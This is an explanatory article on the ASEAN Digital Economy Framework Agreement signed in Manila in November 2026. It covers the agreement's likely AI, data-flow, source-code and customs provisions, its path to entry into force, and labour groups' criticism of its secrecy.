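# The regional agreement covering AI that ASEAN countries signed in 2026

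## What did the ASEAN countries sign in 2026?

Ministers of the 11 countries in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026. This trade agreement covers online commerce, electronic payments, the movement of data across borders, digital identity, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. It has not yet entered into force.

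People who mention a regional agreement on AI development that Southeast Asian countries signed in 2026 almost certainly mean DEFA. They tend to contrast it with the Americas, where they say most countries do not even have a national AI strategy, meaning a plan that a government has adopted for developing and using AI. Whether the contrast is fair depends partly on what kind of document DEFA is, which in turn depends on what ASEAN has the power to do.

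### ASEAN and its documents

ASEAN, founded in 1967, has 11 members: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and Timor-Leste. Timor-Leste, the newest, joined at a summit in Malaysia in October 2025, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026). The members have nearly 700 million people between them and very different governments. Brunei is an absolute monarchy, Vietnam and Laos are one-party communist states, and Indonesia and the Philippines hold competitive elections. Their leaders generally meet at two summits a year under a chair that rotates among the members. The Philippines held the chair in 2026, and President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. passed it to Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, for 2027, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026).

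The ASEAN Charter, the treaty that gives the bloc its legal form, makes consultation and consensus the basis of decisions. In practice a text goes forward when no member objects, so a single government can block or weaken it. ASEAN has no parliament that can pass laws for its members and no court whose rulings their governments must obey. The European Union has both, which is how it could enact an AI Act in 2024 that applies directly in every member state. ASEAN's members can bind themselves on AI only if each government consents to a treaty.

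Such a treaty legally binds its parties once it is in force. A government that breaks its obligations under the treaty violates international law, even if no judge ever hears the case. A binding treaty can still contain articles that require very little. Guides, declarations and roadmaps in which governments state aims without taking on legal duties are called soft law. A government that ignores a soft-law text may irritate its neighbours, but it doesn't break a legal obligation.

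Much of what ASEAN issues is soft law. In the Chair's Statement of its 48th summit, held in Cebu in the Philippines on 8 May 2026, ASEAN (2026) "reaffirmed" its support for the Philippine chairmanship and "underscored" the importance of unity. Neither verb creates an obligation. The Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore, which keeps a register of these texts, lists the statement's entry into force as "Not Applicable", since nothing in such a statement could come into force.

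The verbs in ASEAN's summit reports are a rough guide to what kind of text each document is. At the October 2025 summit, the leaders "signed, adopted, and noted" more than 40 outcome documents, according to The ASEAN Magazine's *The 47th ASEAN Summit and Related Meetings* (2026). Governments sign treaties, such as the one that admitted Timor-Leste, adopt declarations and work plans, and note reports that officials submit. The guide is rough because governments also sign memorandums of understanding, many of which are not binding. That doubt doesn't apply to DEFA, which both ASEAN's governments and the press describe as legally binding.

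### The signing in Manila

The ministers signed the agreement on a Saturday, the day before the 49th ASEAN summit opened, while they were in Manila for the 28th meeting of the ASEAN Economic Community Council. Cristina Roque, the Philippine trade and industry secretary, chaired the council, which oversees the bloc's economic integration. Ranosa-Joshi (2026), in *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*, called the signing the centrepiece of a day that also included work on a free trade agreement with Canada and on financing for infrastructure. At the summit's opening ceremony on Sunday, Marcos handed the signed agreement to ASEAN's Secretary-General, Kao Kim Hourn, whose office customarily keeps the originals of ASEAN's treaties.

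The fullest official list of what the agreement covers is in a statement by the chair of ASEAN's senior economic officials, issued on 30 May 2026 on the end of the negotiations (ASEAN, 2026). It names nine areas: digital trade, online selling across borders, data handling and privacy, digital identity, electronic payments, joint work on cybersecurity and online safety, competition policy, "emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence", and the movement of skilled digital workers between countries. An earlier summary by a Malaysian law firm, Rahmat Lim's *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement substantially concludes, key agreements and MOU signed*, also mentions source-code protection, which limits when a government may demand a company's program code as a condition of entering its market.

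Most of these areas concern ordinary obstacles to doing business across a border. A small manufacturer in Vietnam that sells to a shop in Malaysia has to show customs its papers, get paid in another currency, and check that the buyer exists. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) reports an interview after the signing in which Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, described how the agreement would help. He said electronic trade documents would cut paperwork and administrative costs, digital identities would let a company check whom it is trading with, and clearer rules on transferring data between countries would make it easier to expand into a neighbouring market.

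The agreement extends existing ASEAN systems, including the links between national payment systems, a project for business identification numbers that companies can use across the region, and the ASEAN Single Window, through which customs authorities exchange trade documents electronically. For consumers, Nuval (2026), in *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market*, lists stronger protection of personal information and closer cooperation against cyber threats and online scams.

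Officials and reporters have called DEFA a first in two ways, and both claims hold if read narrowly. Cepeda and Ranosa-Joshi each call it ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. ASEAN's 2019 Electronic Commerce Agreement, which DEFA will replace, covered only online commerce. Marcos went further and called DEFA the first region-wide agreement of its kind in the world, according to 菲律宾商报's *東盟峰會交出百多份成果文件* (2026), a Philippine News Agency dispatch in a Chinese-language Manila newspaper. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed a Digital Economy Partnership Agreement in 2020, but it was not region-wide because the three countries are on different continents.

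### The negotiations, 2023 to 2026

Negotiations began in September 2023. ASEAN's economic ministers announced their "substantial conclusion" on 24 October 2025, after 14 rounds, according to *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2025) by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency. In trade diplomacy, the phrase means that the parties have settled the main parts of a deal but still have some points open. JETRO cautioned that the provisions had not yet gone through legal verification.

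The open points took another seven months to settle. On 9 March 2026 the negotiating committee met for the 18th time, in Taguig, near Manila, to work on the remaining issues. A Philippine trade official said the target was to finish in the first half of the year, according to The Manila Times' *Asean digital economy agreement nears completion* (2026). The Philippines had promised the signing as one of the economic results of its year as ASEAN chair, so its officials had a deadline.

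At a meeting in Cebu on 7 May, the economic ministers instructed their senior officials to resolve all remaining issues. The officials did so in Manila from 27 to 29 May, and their chair announced the result the next day. The members then began their domestic legal procedures, according to Daily Guardian's *ASEAN completes landmark digital economy deal talks*, and signed the agreement in November. The process took three years and two months from the first round of talks to signature.

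The cause of the delay is harder to establish. ASEAN's statement of 30 May refers to "outstanding issues" without naming any, and no official has said publicly which article or government was the last obstacle. Gan came closest to explaining it. *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (CNA, 2026) reports his remark that the agreement took several years and reflects how differently prepared the members are. He told reporters that the countries differ widely in digital infrastructure, regulation and business readiness.

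Gan's explanation is plausible, though diplomatic. A rule that requires no change in Singapore may require a poorer member to write a data protection law or build a payment system first, and under consensus that member can withhold its agreement until the text allows for this. The compromise fits this explanation, since it lets countries that are ready go ahead with a given project and others join later. But governments also disagree about data and source code for reasons of security and control that have little to do with readiness, and Gan's explanation would not reveal such a dispute if there was one.

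### Is it an agreement on AI development?

DEFA is a digital economy agreement with provisions on AI, so it is only loosely an AI agreement, and the people who made it have consistently presented it that way. The official list of subjects gives AI as an example of "emerging technologies", the eighth of nine areas. Gan named digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents as projects that might come first under the agreement. Roque said at the ceremony that DEFA "extends the benefits of trade beyond physical borders". Reporters outside the region understood it the same way, and Euronews titled its report *Southeast Asian nations sign digital trade deal to ease payments* (2026).

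When ASEAN officials call DEFA a development tool, they mean economic development, specifically narrowing the gaps between richer and poorer members and bringing small firms into digital trade. They do not mean a joint programme to build AI systems.

The looser description has some basis, because the text includes AI and politicians have talked up that part of it. At his press conference at the end of the summit, Marcos moved from DEFA to AI and said that ASEAN would not accept being merely a customer of the AI revolution and should help to steer it. Someone who heard little beyond that remark could easily think the ministers had signed an AI pact.

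The description would be accurate if ASEAN had signed some other document on AI in 2026, so the year's output is worth checking. For the May summit in Cebu, ASEAN lists six outcome documents on its website:

- a leaders' declaration on maritime cooperation
- a leaders' statement on the crisis in the Middle East
- the Chair's Statement
- a protocol amending the ASEAN Charter
- a declaration on young people in climate action and disaster resilience
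- a leaders' statement on disaster response

None of the six listed documents is about AI, but the list is incomplete. According to RRI's *Secretary-General of ASEAN Highlights Key Outcomes of the 48th ASEAN Summit* (2026), the Secretary-General counted at least 18 documents that the leaders adopted or noted at the summit.

The November summit produced far more documents. *Priority economic deliverables to be completed before PH ends ASEAN chairship* (Millenas, 2026) reports that Marcos spoke of more than 100 outcome documents at the opening session, and *Marcos hails Philippines' ASEAN chairship, highlights over 100 outcomes* (Sarabia, 2026) reports that he repeated the figure at the close. *ASEAN đang định hình tương lai khu vực* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam, gives a higher number. Citing the Philippine News Agency, it says the leaders adopted or noted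 150 or more documents after their meetings on 15 November, and that four others were signed the day before. DEFA was also signed that day, so it is probably one of the four. With so many documents, reporters could have missed a minor text on AI. It is much less likely that 11 governments signed a treaty on AI and that Marcos, who chaired the summit, left it out when he listed the year's achievements.

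Marcos mentioned one other document with AI in its title, a declaration on preventing online sexual abuse, and child sexual abuse or exploitation material, in digital and AI environments. He said it strengthens ASEAN's commitment to protecting children as AI spreads. The leaders adopted the declaration but, as far as 菲律宾商报 reported, did not sign it. Unlike DEFA, a declaration of this type is soft law. It addresses a particular crime that AI makes easier to commit, whereas DEFA treats AI as part of an economy that its signatories want to enlarge. The Hanoi Digital Declaration, which comes from ASEAN's digital ministers, is also soft law. DEFA is therefore the only regional agreement covering AI that ASEAN countries are known to have signed in 2026, and AI is one of its many subjects.

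## What does the agreement say about AI?

The agreement covers AI, but the wording of its AI provisions was not public in mid-November 2026. Available evidence suggests that it commits governments to cooperate on AI and puts no duties on the companies that build AI systems. Other parts of the agreement may affect those companies more, especially the rules on moving data between countries and on when a government can demand a program's code.

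### Publication of the text

The text of DEFA was not yet public on 15 November, the day after the signing, according to *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. This was based on a check of two dispatches from the Philippine News Agency, one from the Malaysian agency Bernama, and the DEFA page of Singapore's trade ministry, where the ministry had said it expected the text to be released at the signing. The delay may be ordinary, but it was avoidable. The 15 governments that signed the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a large Asian trade pact, in November 2020 released its text the same day.

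The evidence about DEFA's contents comes from official summaries, ministers' remarks and analysts' forecasts from before the signing. None of it quotes the agreement's articles, and the summaries mention different subjects. In reporting the speech that Roque, the Philippine trade secretary, gave at the ceremony, the Philippine news agency listed digital trade, online selling, data protection, cybersecurity, consumer protection and electronic waste, while Bernama listed online selling, payments and data flows. Neither list included AI, but the Singaporean ministry's page named it as a new issue that the agreement addresses, so a subject missing from a summary may still be in the treaty.

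In March 2025 the EU-ASEAN Business Council (2025), which represents European multinationals in the region, published online its suggestions for DEFA's draft text, modelled partly on earlier trade agreements. The document is easy to mistake for the treaty, but it contains one lobby's proposals and isn't a reliable guide to what the governments signed.

### The AI provision

How much a treaty article requires depends largely on its verb. If the parties "shall" do something, they must do it. If they "shall endeavour" to do it, they must try, but failing doesn't breach the treaty. If they "recognise" that something is important, they have no duty to act. DEFA is binding, but its AI provision could use any of these verbs.

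Most of the evidence suggests that the agreement provides for cooperation on AI rather than binding obligations. The *Framework for Negotiating ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (ASEAN, 2023), which set the aims of the negotiations, treated AI as a matter for cooperation. JETRO (2025) expected the AI part to consist of capacity building, which in practice means training officials and sharing expertise. The official summary that ASEAN (2026) issued in May mentions no obligation about AI, and Singapore's ministry wrote only that the agreement addresses the issue.

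The main evidence that DEFA does set rules on AI comes from Cepeda, who wrote from the signing that it establishes common rules on digital trade, data flows, payments, cybersecurity and AI. But this is one phrase covering five subjects in a news report, and a journalist could reasonably write it about an agreement that had strict rules on payments and only a promise to cooperate on AI.

The best available model for such a promise is Article 8.2 of the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore. Singapore belongs to both agreements, and trade negotiators often start from wording their governments have already accepted. In the article's first two paragraphs, the parties recognise that the use of AI is spreading, that frameworks for its "trusted, safe and responsible use" matter, and that compatibility between countries' frameworks would help. In the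 last two, they "shall endeavour" to promote the adoption of such frameworks and, when adopting them, to take into account internationally recognised principles, including transparency, fairness, explainability and human-centred values.

Article 8.2 does not ban any type of AI system, require companies to test their systems, create a regulator or set aside money. A government could break it only by making no real effort, which another government would find hard to prove. Singapore, the ASEAN member with the most experience of digital agreements, took a similar approach to AI in its later ones with Australia and the United Kingdom, so a strict AI article in DEFA would be a departure for Singapore.

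If DEFA follows Article 8.2, it will put into a treaty the encouragement that ASEAN's voluntary AI guides already give members. The OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* describes those guides as adaptable to each country's readiness. The change would be small, with little effect on developers. DEFA might put more weight on training and technical help than DEPA does, because DEFA's members range from Singapore to Laos and Timor-Leste, whereas DEPA's three founders all had capable regulators when they signed.

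Members may also have left some decisions about AI to later talks. *How ASEAN is testing the concept of digital multilateralism*, an article on the website of VCCI, Vietnam's chamber of commerce, links the negotiators' decision to add AI to the future. ASEAN's own summary calls the agreement's provisions "forward-looking". Neither remark provides a timetable or a mandate for further negotiation. A clause committing members to negotiate AI rules by a given date would matter more than a general promise to cooperate, and the published text will show whether the agreement contains such a clause.

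### Data flows and their exceptions

A company that builds an AI system usually needs data to train the model, and customers then send it more data whenever they use the product. If the company's servers are in one country and the people supplying the data are in another, data crosses a border at both stages. Some governments require companies to store or process certain data inside the country, a policy called data localisation. Developers must then rent servers in each market or do without some of their training data. A global company can absorb the cost more easily than a start-up.

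Trade agreements that cover data flows generally require governments to let data cross borders for business purposes, with listed exceptions. The exceptions determine how much the rule constrains governments, and two existing agreements in the region show how much those exceptions can differ.

The stricter one is the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam. It allows a government to restrict data transfers for a legitimate public policy objective such as privacy, but the restriction must not be a disguised barrier to trade and must go no further than the objective requires. Another member can argue that a milder restriction would have been enough. Under RCEP, the government imposing the restriction decides for itself whether it is necessary, so other members mostly can't make this argument.

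JETRO predicted that DEFA would follow RCEP and leave members broad room for data localisation, national security and privacy measures. It also warned that exemptions could weaken the binding commitments. In *ASEAN concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)*, techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, expected a ban on "unnecessary" data localisation. This sounds stricter, but both forecasts could be right, because a ban would restrain governments very little if each could decide for itself what is necessary. It would have some force if other members could contest those decisions.

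After the signing, Singapore's Gan Kim Yong told reporters, including Cepeda, that countries ready to ease data flows in particular sectors could do so together, with safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. Data might then move more freely among five members' banks, for example, before it does among all 11 members' hospitals. A general rule may exist alongside these arrangements, but an AI company cannot safely assume that the agreement will open every kind of data in every member country when it takes effect.

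techUK also expected members to recognise one another's data protection regimes. Under mutual recognition, a government accepts another country's privacy law as good enough and stops asking exporters of data to prove it case by case. This could save a small AI company more than a general promise of free flow, because much of its cost is in contracts, assessments and lawyers' time. It would work only between countries with laws to recognise, and not every ASEAN member has a general data protection law.

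Members that already have stricter commitments will keep them. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN’s New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* explains that DEFA will exist alongside the CPTPP's chapter on electronic commerce, which covers data flows, localisation and source code. The CPTPP already protects data transfers between Vietnam and Malaysia. DEFA could make more difference to countries outside the CPTPP, such as Thailand and the Philippines.

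### Source code

Source code is the instructions that programmers write for a computer. It is less certain that DEFA protects source code from governments' demands than that it covers data. ASEAN's official list of nine areas doesn't mention source code, but two law firms' summaries do. One of them, Rajah & Tann Asia's *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026), lists it with AI and financial technology among the emerging areas that the agreement should address.

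*Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA* (Mahusin and Prilliadi, 2025) covers the issue most fully. The paper, from the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia, a policy institute in Jakarta, advised the negotiators on how to write the rule.

Developers want secrecy because the other legal protections for software are weak. Copyright covers the code as written but not the idea behind it, so a competitor can write new code that uses the same method. Patents expire, and patent offices may consider some machine-learning methods too abstract to protect. Many companies therefore rely on trade secret law, which protects information only while it stays secret. A company that hands its code to a foreign ministry has to trust every official who sees it, and may suspect that the ministry will pass it to a local competitor.

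Regulators still have good reasons to look at the code. They may need to check whether a program that screens loan applicants discriminates against some of them, whether an app sends personal data where the law forbids it, or whether sellers' pricing software is suppressing competition. They can do this without making the code public. Mahusin and Prilliadi distinguish disclosure, in which code spreads beyond the regulator, from access, in which officials examine it under controlled conditions, for instance on the company's premises or through a third party that holds a copy.

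Several ASEAN governments already have legal powers to obtain source code or disclose trade secrets. Indonesia requires companies that write customised software for public bodies to hand over the code or deposit it with a third party. Malaysian investigators with a magistrate's warrant can compel access to encrypted data and, where necessary, source code. Thai agencies can disclose trade secrets to protect public health or safety, but not for commercial purposes. A source-code rule in DEFA without exceptions could conflict with some of these laws.

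Existing agreements handle the conflict in different ways, as Mahusin and Prilliadi describe them:

| Agreement | Ban on demanding source code for market access | Access for regulators | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Yes, generally for mass-market software | Governments may require changes to code, with no explicit guarantee of access | Not mentioned |
| UK–Singapore and Korea–Singapore digital agreements | Yes | Allowed for investigations, enforcement and court cases | Protected where the source code expresses them |
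| EU–Singapore Digital Trade Agreement | Yes | Allowed both before and after a product reaches the market | Not explicitly mentioned |
| DEPA | No binding rule | No binding rule | No binding rule |

Under the CPTPP, a regulator may be able to order a company to fix its code but has no explicit right to read it first. The newer agreements close much of that gap. Governments have also become warier of source-code rules, and the United States withdrew the one it had proposed in e-commerce talks at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

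Most recent agreements accept that investigators sometimes need access to companies' code, so the harder disagreement is over when they should get it. Access before a complaint lets a regulator keep a faulty medical diagnosis system off the market instead of waiting until it may have harmed someone, but the regulator will also handle the code of many companies that have done nothing wrong. Mahusin and Prilliadi recommended a ban on forced disclosure, with exceptions for access both before and after a complaint, and safeguards against leaks. Their position is the stronger one for AI systems that make decisions about credit, health or jobs, because a badly designed system can harm thousands of people before any of them knows to complain, while a leak harms one company and controlled access can make leaks unlikely.

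During the talks, civil society groups similarly asked that governments keep the power to audit source code and algorithms, partly to combat bias and discrimination. The groups also feared that the agreement could strengthen technology monopolies. The Consumers Association of Penang published their statement as *ASEAN Civil Society Urges Transparency and Public Engagement*.

Older source-code rules also did not anticipate how AI models work. The code that runs a language model is often fairly short and similar from one company to another. The model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A regulator trying to find out why a chatbot treats Thai and Filipino customers differently will learn little from the code alone, and more from testing the model or examining its training data. A rule that protects "source code" may not cover weights at all,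 and it is debatable whether a rule that extends to algorithms would. If DEFA leaves these terms undefined, companies and regulators will each be able to claim that the text supports their position.

### Customs duties and the movement of workers

In 1998 the members of the WTO agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software. They renewed the agreement for more than two decades, but it has now lapsed. A techUK note from June 2026, republished by Wired-Gov, describes DEFA as binding its members to a similar ban. techUK wrote the note before any text of DEFA was public, and ASEAN's official summary doesn't mention the ban.

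The ban would matter to AI companies because they deliver almost everything they sell over the internet. It would save them little money at first, since governments that kept the WTO promise were not charging these duties anyway, but it would stop governments from introducing them later. That was a real possibility, since Indonesia had added software and other digital goods to its tariff schedule in 2018 at a rate of zero, which it could later have raised.

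Indonesia has also argued that the WTO promise covered only the transmission, not its content. On that reading, a government could charge duty on a program but not on its electronic delivery. DEFA's definition of an electronic transmission will show whether the members settled that dispute. Such bans on customs duties normally don't affect domestic taxes, so an AI company would still pay value-added tax where it applies.

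The rule on workers is the vaguest of the four general rules. ASEAN lists "digital talent mobility" among the agreement's areas without saying whether members must admit anyone. AI engineers are scarce in much of the region, and a company may want to send a specialist abroad for a few months to install a system. ASEAN's existing agreements on recognising qualifications cover professions such as nursing, accountancy and engineering, but none is specifically for software or AI specialists. DEFA is more likely to encourage governments to recognise digital skills than to oblige them to issue visas, because governments rarely give up control over work permits in a trade agreement about something else.

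### An illustration: a customer-service model in four countries

In a hypothetical case, a software company in Kuala Lumpur builds a model that answers online shoppers' questions. A Thai retailer and a Vietnamese retailer each supply two years of customers' messages as training data, and the company sells the finished service to a retailer in the Philippines. DEFA's exact rules are unknown, so its role in each step is inferred from the subjects it covers.

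The messages first have to reach Malaysia, so the rules on data flows apply. Thailand's data protection law allows personal data to be sent to countries with adequate protection, or on other grounds such as consent. Vietnam's law requires the exporter to assess the transfer's effects and file the assessment with the Ministry of Public Security. DEFA could limit how far the two governments may restrict the transfer, but it wouldn't cancel either law. If the agreement provides for mutual recognition, that could reduce the paperwork. The Vietnamese retailer can also rely on the CPTPP, whereas the Thai one has the weaker protection of RCEP.

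Training takes place in Malaysia, and the relevant part of DEFA for this step is its AI provision. If it resembles Article 8.2 of DEPA, the Malaysian government should promote responsible AI, but the company has no obligations under it. Whether the shoppers agreed to this use of their messages is a question for Thai and Vietnamese privacy law. If they did not, the company could lose the data even if it complied with every trade rule.

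If the agreement bans customs duties on electronic transmissions and defines them broadly enough, the ban applies when the company delivers the service to the Philippines over the internet. Philippine value-added tax on foreign digital services would still be due. When Filipino shoppers use the service, their messages travel to the servers in Kuala Lumpur, so the data-flow rules apply again, this time alongside the Philippine Data Privacy Act. This transfer continues for as long as the service runs, and the company has to prepare for it as well as for the transfer of its training data.

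A Philippine agency might refuse to let the product in until it receives the complete source code. A typical source-code rule would forbid that demand. Malaysia could object under DEFA but not under the CPTPP, because the Philippines is not a member. If shoppers instead complained that the system gives refunds to people who write in English but refuses those who write in Tagalog, the newer agreements would allow the agency to inspect it. The agency would probably learn more from sending a few hundred test messages in each language than from reading the code, and it could do so without access to anyone's secrets.

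Finally, the company wants to station an engineer in Manila for six months. That falls under talent mobility, and the engineer will almost certainly still need a Philippine work permit.

### The labour groups' complaint

Liang (2026) reported in *Civil society groups question ASEAN’s digital economy pact* that in September 2026 civil society groups urged ASEAN to release the secret text and to strengthen safeguards for privacy, for workers and for governments' freedom to regulate. Two Philippine labour groups renewed the criticism on 15 November, the day after the ministers signed. They were Sentro, a national labour centre, and KAGULONG, an organisation of motorcycle riders, many of whom work through delivery and transport apps.

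Damicog (2026) reports in *Labor Groups Demand Transparency in ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement* that Sentro called the signing "a serious failure of democratic accountability" and argued that Filipinos had no chance to examine or debate the agreement's contents. Both groups demanded that the government publish the agreement and hold public consultations. Sentro also wanted a Senate vote and an independent assessment of the agreement's effects, including those on employment, competition, taxation and data protection.

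KAGULONG's demands were closer to its members' working lives. It asked for guarantees of fair earnings, collective bargaining, social security and safety at work, and for protection against arbitrary decisions by platforms. Sentro explained the concern about arbitrary decisions, warning that opaque algorithms and automated decisions could give platforms more power over workers' livelihoods. It also feared that the country would become a source of data and cheap digital labour while the profits went elsewhere.

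The groups' complaint about secrecy was well founded, at least when they made it. It is harder to judge whether consultation was as limited as they say. Business groups did send in proposals, as the European companies' draft shows, but this doesn't establish that any government showed them the negotiating text or took their advice.

The complaint about safeguards can't be confirmed or dismissed without the text of the agreement's articles. ASEAN's official list includes privacy, online safety and competition policy but not labour rights, which gives the groups some reason for concern. The source-code rule could matter a lot to app workers. If an algorithm suspends a rider's account, a labour inspector needs to be able to find out why, and that would be harder if the rule protected algorithms without an exception for regulators. The exceptions that Mahusin and Prilliadi recommended would leave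 the inspector's powers largely intact.

Damicog's report contains no reply from the Philippine government. On the Senate's role, the groups can cite Marie Sherylyn Aquia, a director at the trade department, who had already said in March 2026 that in the Philippines the agreement "will have to be ratified", as BusinessWorld reported. She didn't mention the Senate, but the Philippine constitution requires two-thirds of all senators to concur before a treaty is valid. If the government submits DEFA as a treaty, the senators will need the text to vote on it.

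## How binding is the agreement, and when does it start?

DEFA will probably become binding on 13 May 2027, 180 days after the signing, but a government that breaks it will face little risk of a formal penalty. ASEAN has had a procedure for trade disputes since 1996, and apparently no member has ever brought a case under it. The agreement also lets countries join projects when they are ready and restrict data on grounds such as national security.

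### From signature to effect

A minister's signature usually settles a treaty's wording but doesn't make its obligations binding. In the meantime, customary international law requires the country to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Its government then obtains the approval that domestic law requires, from the cabinet in some countries and from parliament in others, and notifies ASEAN's Secretary-General. The treaty's final articles specify when it enters into force, either after a set period or a certain number of ratifications.

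Officials have described DEFA's start in different ways. Singapore's trade ministry announced on the day of the signing that the agreement will enter into force 180 days later, as Cepeda and Ranosa-Joshi both reported. The ASEAN Secretariat expects "early 2027", according to EconoTimes' *ASEAN Signs Digital Pact as Wong Urges Payment and Energy Links* (2026), which noted the discrepancy. Singapore's Gan Kim Yong also gave the vaguer date, saying he hoped the agreement could come into force in early 2027, according to AsiaOne's *ASEAN digital economy deal to boost payments, trade and business opportunities* (2026).

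A mid-May start is late for "early 2027", but officials may have been rounding. Ratification is a bigger reason for doubt. Aquia, the Philippine trade official, told BusinessWorld in March that the agreement would need domestic approval in each country after the signing, though she still expected it to take effect in 2027. In November 2025, JETRO had estimated that approval would take 12 to 18 months from signature, which would put the start between November 2027 and May 2028. But JETRO was outside the negotiations and made its estimate before the final articles were settled. Singapore's ministry has the signed text, so its figure of 180 days deserves more weight.

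ASEAN's treaties have used "180 days" in two ways. In the 2009 investment agreement, it was the deadline for all members to ratify. They missed that deadline, and the agreement took effect after three years. ASEAN's services agreement took effect exactly 180 days after the last signature. If DEFA works like the services agreement, it will take effect on 13 May, and any member that has not finished its procedures by then will probably be bound later. If it works like the investment agreement, 13 May is only a target, and DEFA will not take effect until the last member ratifies. The ministry's unqualified wording suggests a firm date, while Gan's "hope" fits better with a target.

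| ASEAN agreement | Signed | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | February 2009 | March 2012 | 3 years 1 month |
| Electronic commerce | November 2018 (first signatures) | December 2021 | 3 years |
| Services | October 2020 (last signature) | April 2021 | 180 days |
| Petroleum security | October 2025 | Not by mid-November 2026 | Over 1 year so far |

The petroleum agreement, by contrast, takes effect 90 days after the tenth country deposits its ratification, according to EconoTimes, so two reluctant governments in a bloc of 11 can delay it. But Gan said the upgraded goods agreement, which ministers signed in October 2025, was on track to take effect by the end of 2026, earlier than the planned 2027 start.

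Timor-Leste's representatives took part in the ceremony in Manila, but its formal accession to DEFA still depends on further procedures, according to Radar Digital's *ASEAN signs DEFA agreement for digital trade and payments* (2026), which attributes this to Singapore's trade ministry. The agreement may therefore bind at most ten countries on 13 May. Gan (2026), in *Written reply to PQ on Bilateral Economic Engagement Strategies*, told Singapore's parliament in January that Timor-Leste had to accede to all of ASEAN's treaties, which would take time. It had already acceded to at least one, the protocol on trade disputes (ASEAN, 2019), on 24 November 2025, within a month of joining the bloc.

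Entry into force creates duties between governments. In several members, including Singapore and Malaysia, a treaty does not change domestic law until the legislature or a ministry acts on it, so a company there can't simply rely on DEFA in court. According to an article on VCCI's website, each member must still implement the commitments after signing, and the real benefits may emerge only then.

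### What changes when DEFA replaces the 2019 agreement

ASEAN's members already have a binding treaty on part of this subject, the 2019 Agreement on Electronic Commerce. VietnamPlus' *ASEAN countries sign first agreement on e-commerce* reported that economic ministers signed it in Singapore on 12 November 2018, but the official register lists the signing as 22 January 2019 in Hanoi. Some countries had to pass legislation before they could ratify it. Indonesia passed Law 4 of 2021, which contains the agreement's full text.

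The objectives of ASEAN (2019) are to make online sales across borders easier and to build trust in them. Much of the wording is weak. One clause says members "shall endeavour to recognise the importance" of technology neutrality, the principle that rules should not favour one technology over another, so governments only have to try to acknowledge that the principle matters. The clauses on data are more substantial but leave wide gaps. Members agreed to work towards reducing barriers to data flows, except in financial services. They also agreed not to make foreign companies keep their computers in the country, but "subject to their respective laws and regulations", so a government that already had a law requiring this could keep it.

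DEFA adds less to the old agreement than its list of nine areas suggests. ASEAN's *E Commerce Work Plan* (2022), which set out how members would carry out the old agreement from 2021 to 2025, already included electronic payments, competition, data protection, cybersecurity and the location of data centres. The clearest additions are AI and the movement of skilled workers, neither of which was a subject of the plan. Digital identity is partly new, since the plan covered electronic signatures and authentication but not a shared system for identifying companies.

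The larger change may be to members' obligations on subjects already covered. On customs duties, for example, the work plan provided only for sharing information. If DEFA contains the ban on duties that the techUK note on Wired-Gov describes, it will limit what governments may charge. Obligations on data flows could also become stricter if the new articles drop the deference to domestic law.

If some members join DEFA late, it may not replace the 2019 rules everywhere at once. Under the general law of treaties, two countries that share only an older agreement normally remain bound by it until it ends. Unless DEFA's final articles provide otherwise, the new rules could apply to a company's sales in one country and the 2019 rules to its sales in another.

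### Countries that move first

The ASEAN Charter allows some members to carry out an economic commitment before others if all members agree. Officials call this formula "ASEAN Minus X". DEFA uses the same idea for its projects.

Gan defends this as a way to move faster, telling reporters, including Cepeda, that it lets ASEAN progress "not at the slowest member". Under strict consensus, a payment link between Singapore and Thailand would have to wait until banks in Timor-Leste could use it too. The delay would not help Timor-Leste, and the countries that were ready would have no working system to show the rest.

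Payments are also the best evidence that the method can work. *The Two-Trillion-Dollar Question* (Rafitrandi and Setiawan, 2026), a commentary for the Jakarta think tank CSIS Indonesia, describes how ASEAN's central banks adopted a common policy in 2019 and encouraged pairs of countries to connect their systems. Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand then signed a joint initiative in 2022. An Indonesian can now pay in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand by scanning a QR code, and ASEAN aims to have a fully integrated network by 2030. But by mid-2025, such payments across Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had totalled only about $105 million.

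Rafitrandi and Setiawan also caution that central banks led this successful work on payments, and that other parts of the digital economy have no institutions as strong. Two central banks that want to link their systems can agree on a technical standard and test it. Moving health records or AI training data between two countries may involve a privacy regulator, a health ministry and a security agency on each side, any of which may be unwilling.

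Optional participation could also leave the poorer members further behind. ASEAN describes DEFA as a way to narrow development gaps, but the countries most likely to start a project are those that already have the best systems. A small exporter in Laos could wait years for its government to join while its competitors in Thailand got faster payments and simpler customs paperwork. By then the founding countries would have chosen the technical standards, and Laos would have to adopt them or stay out.

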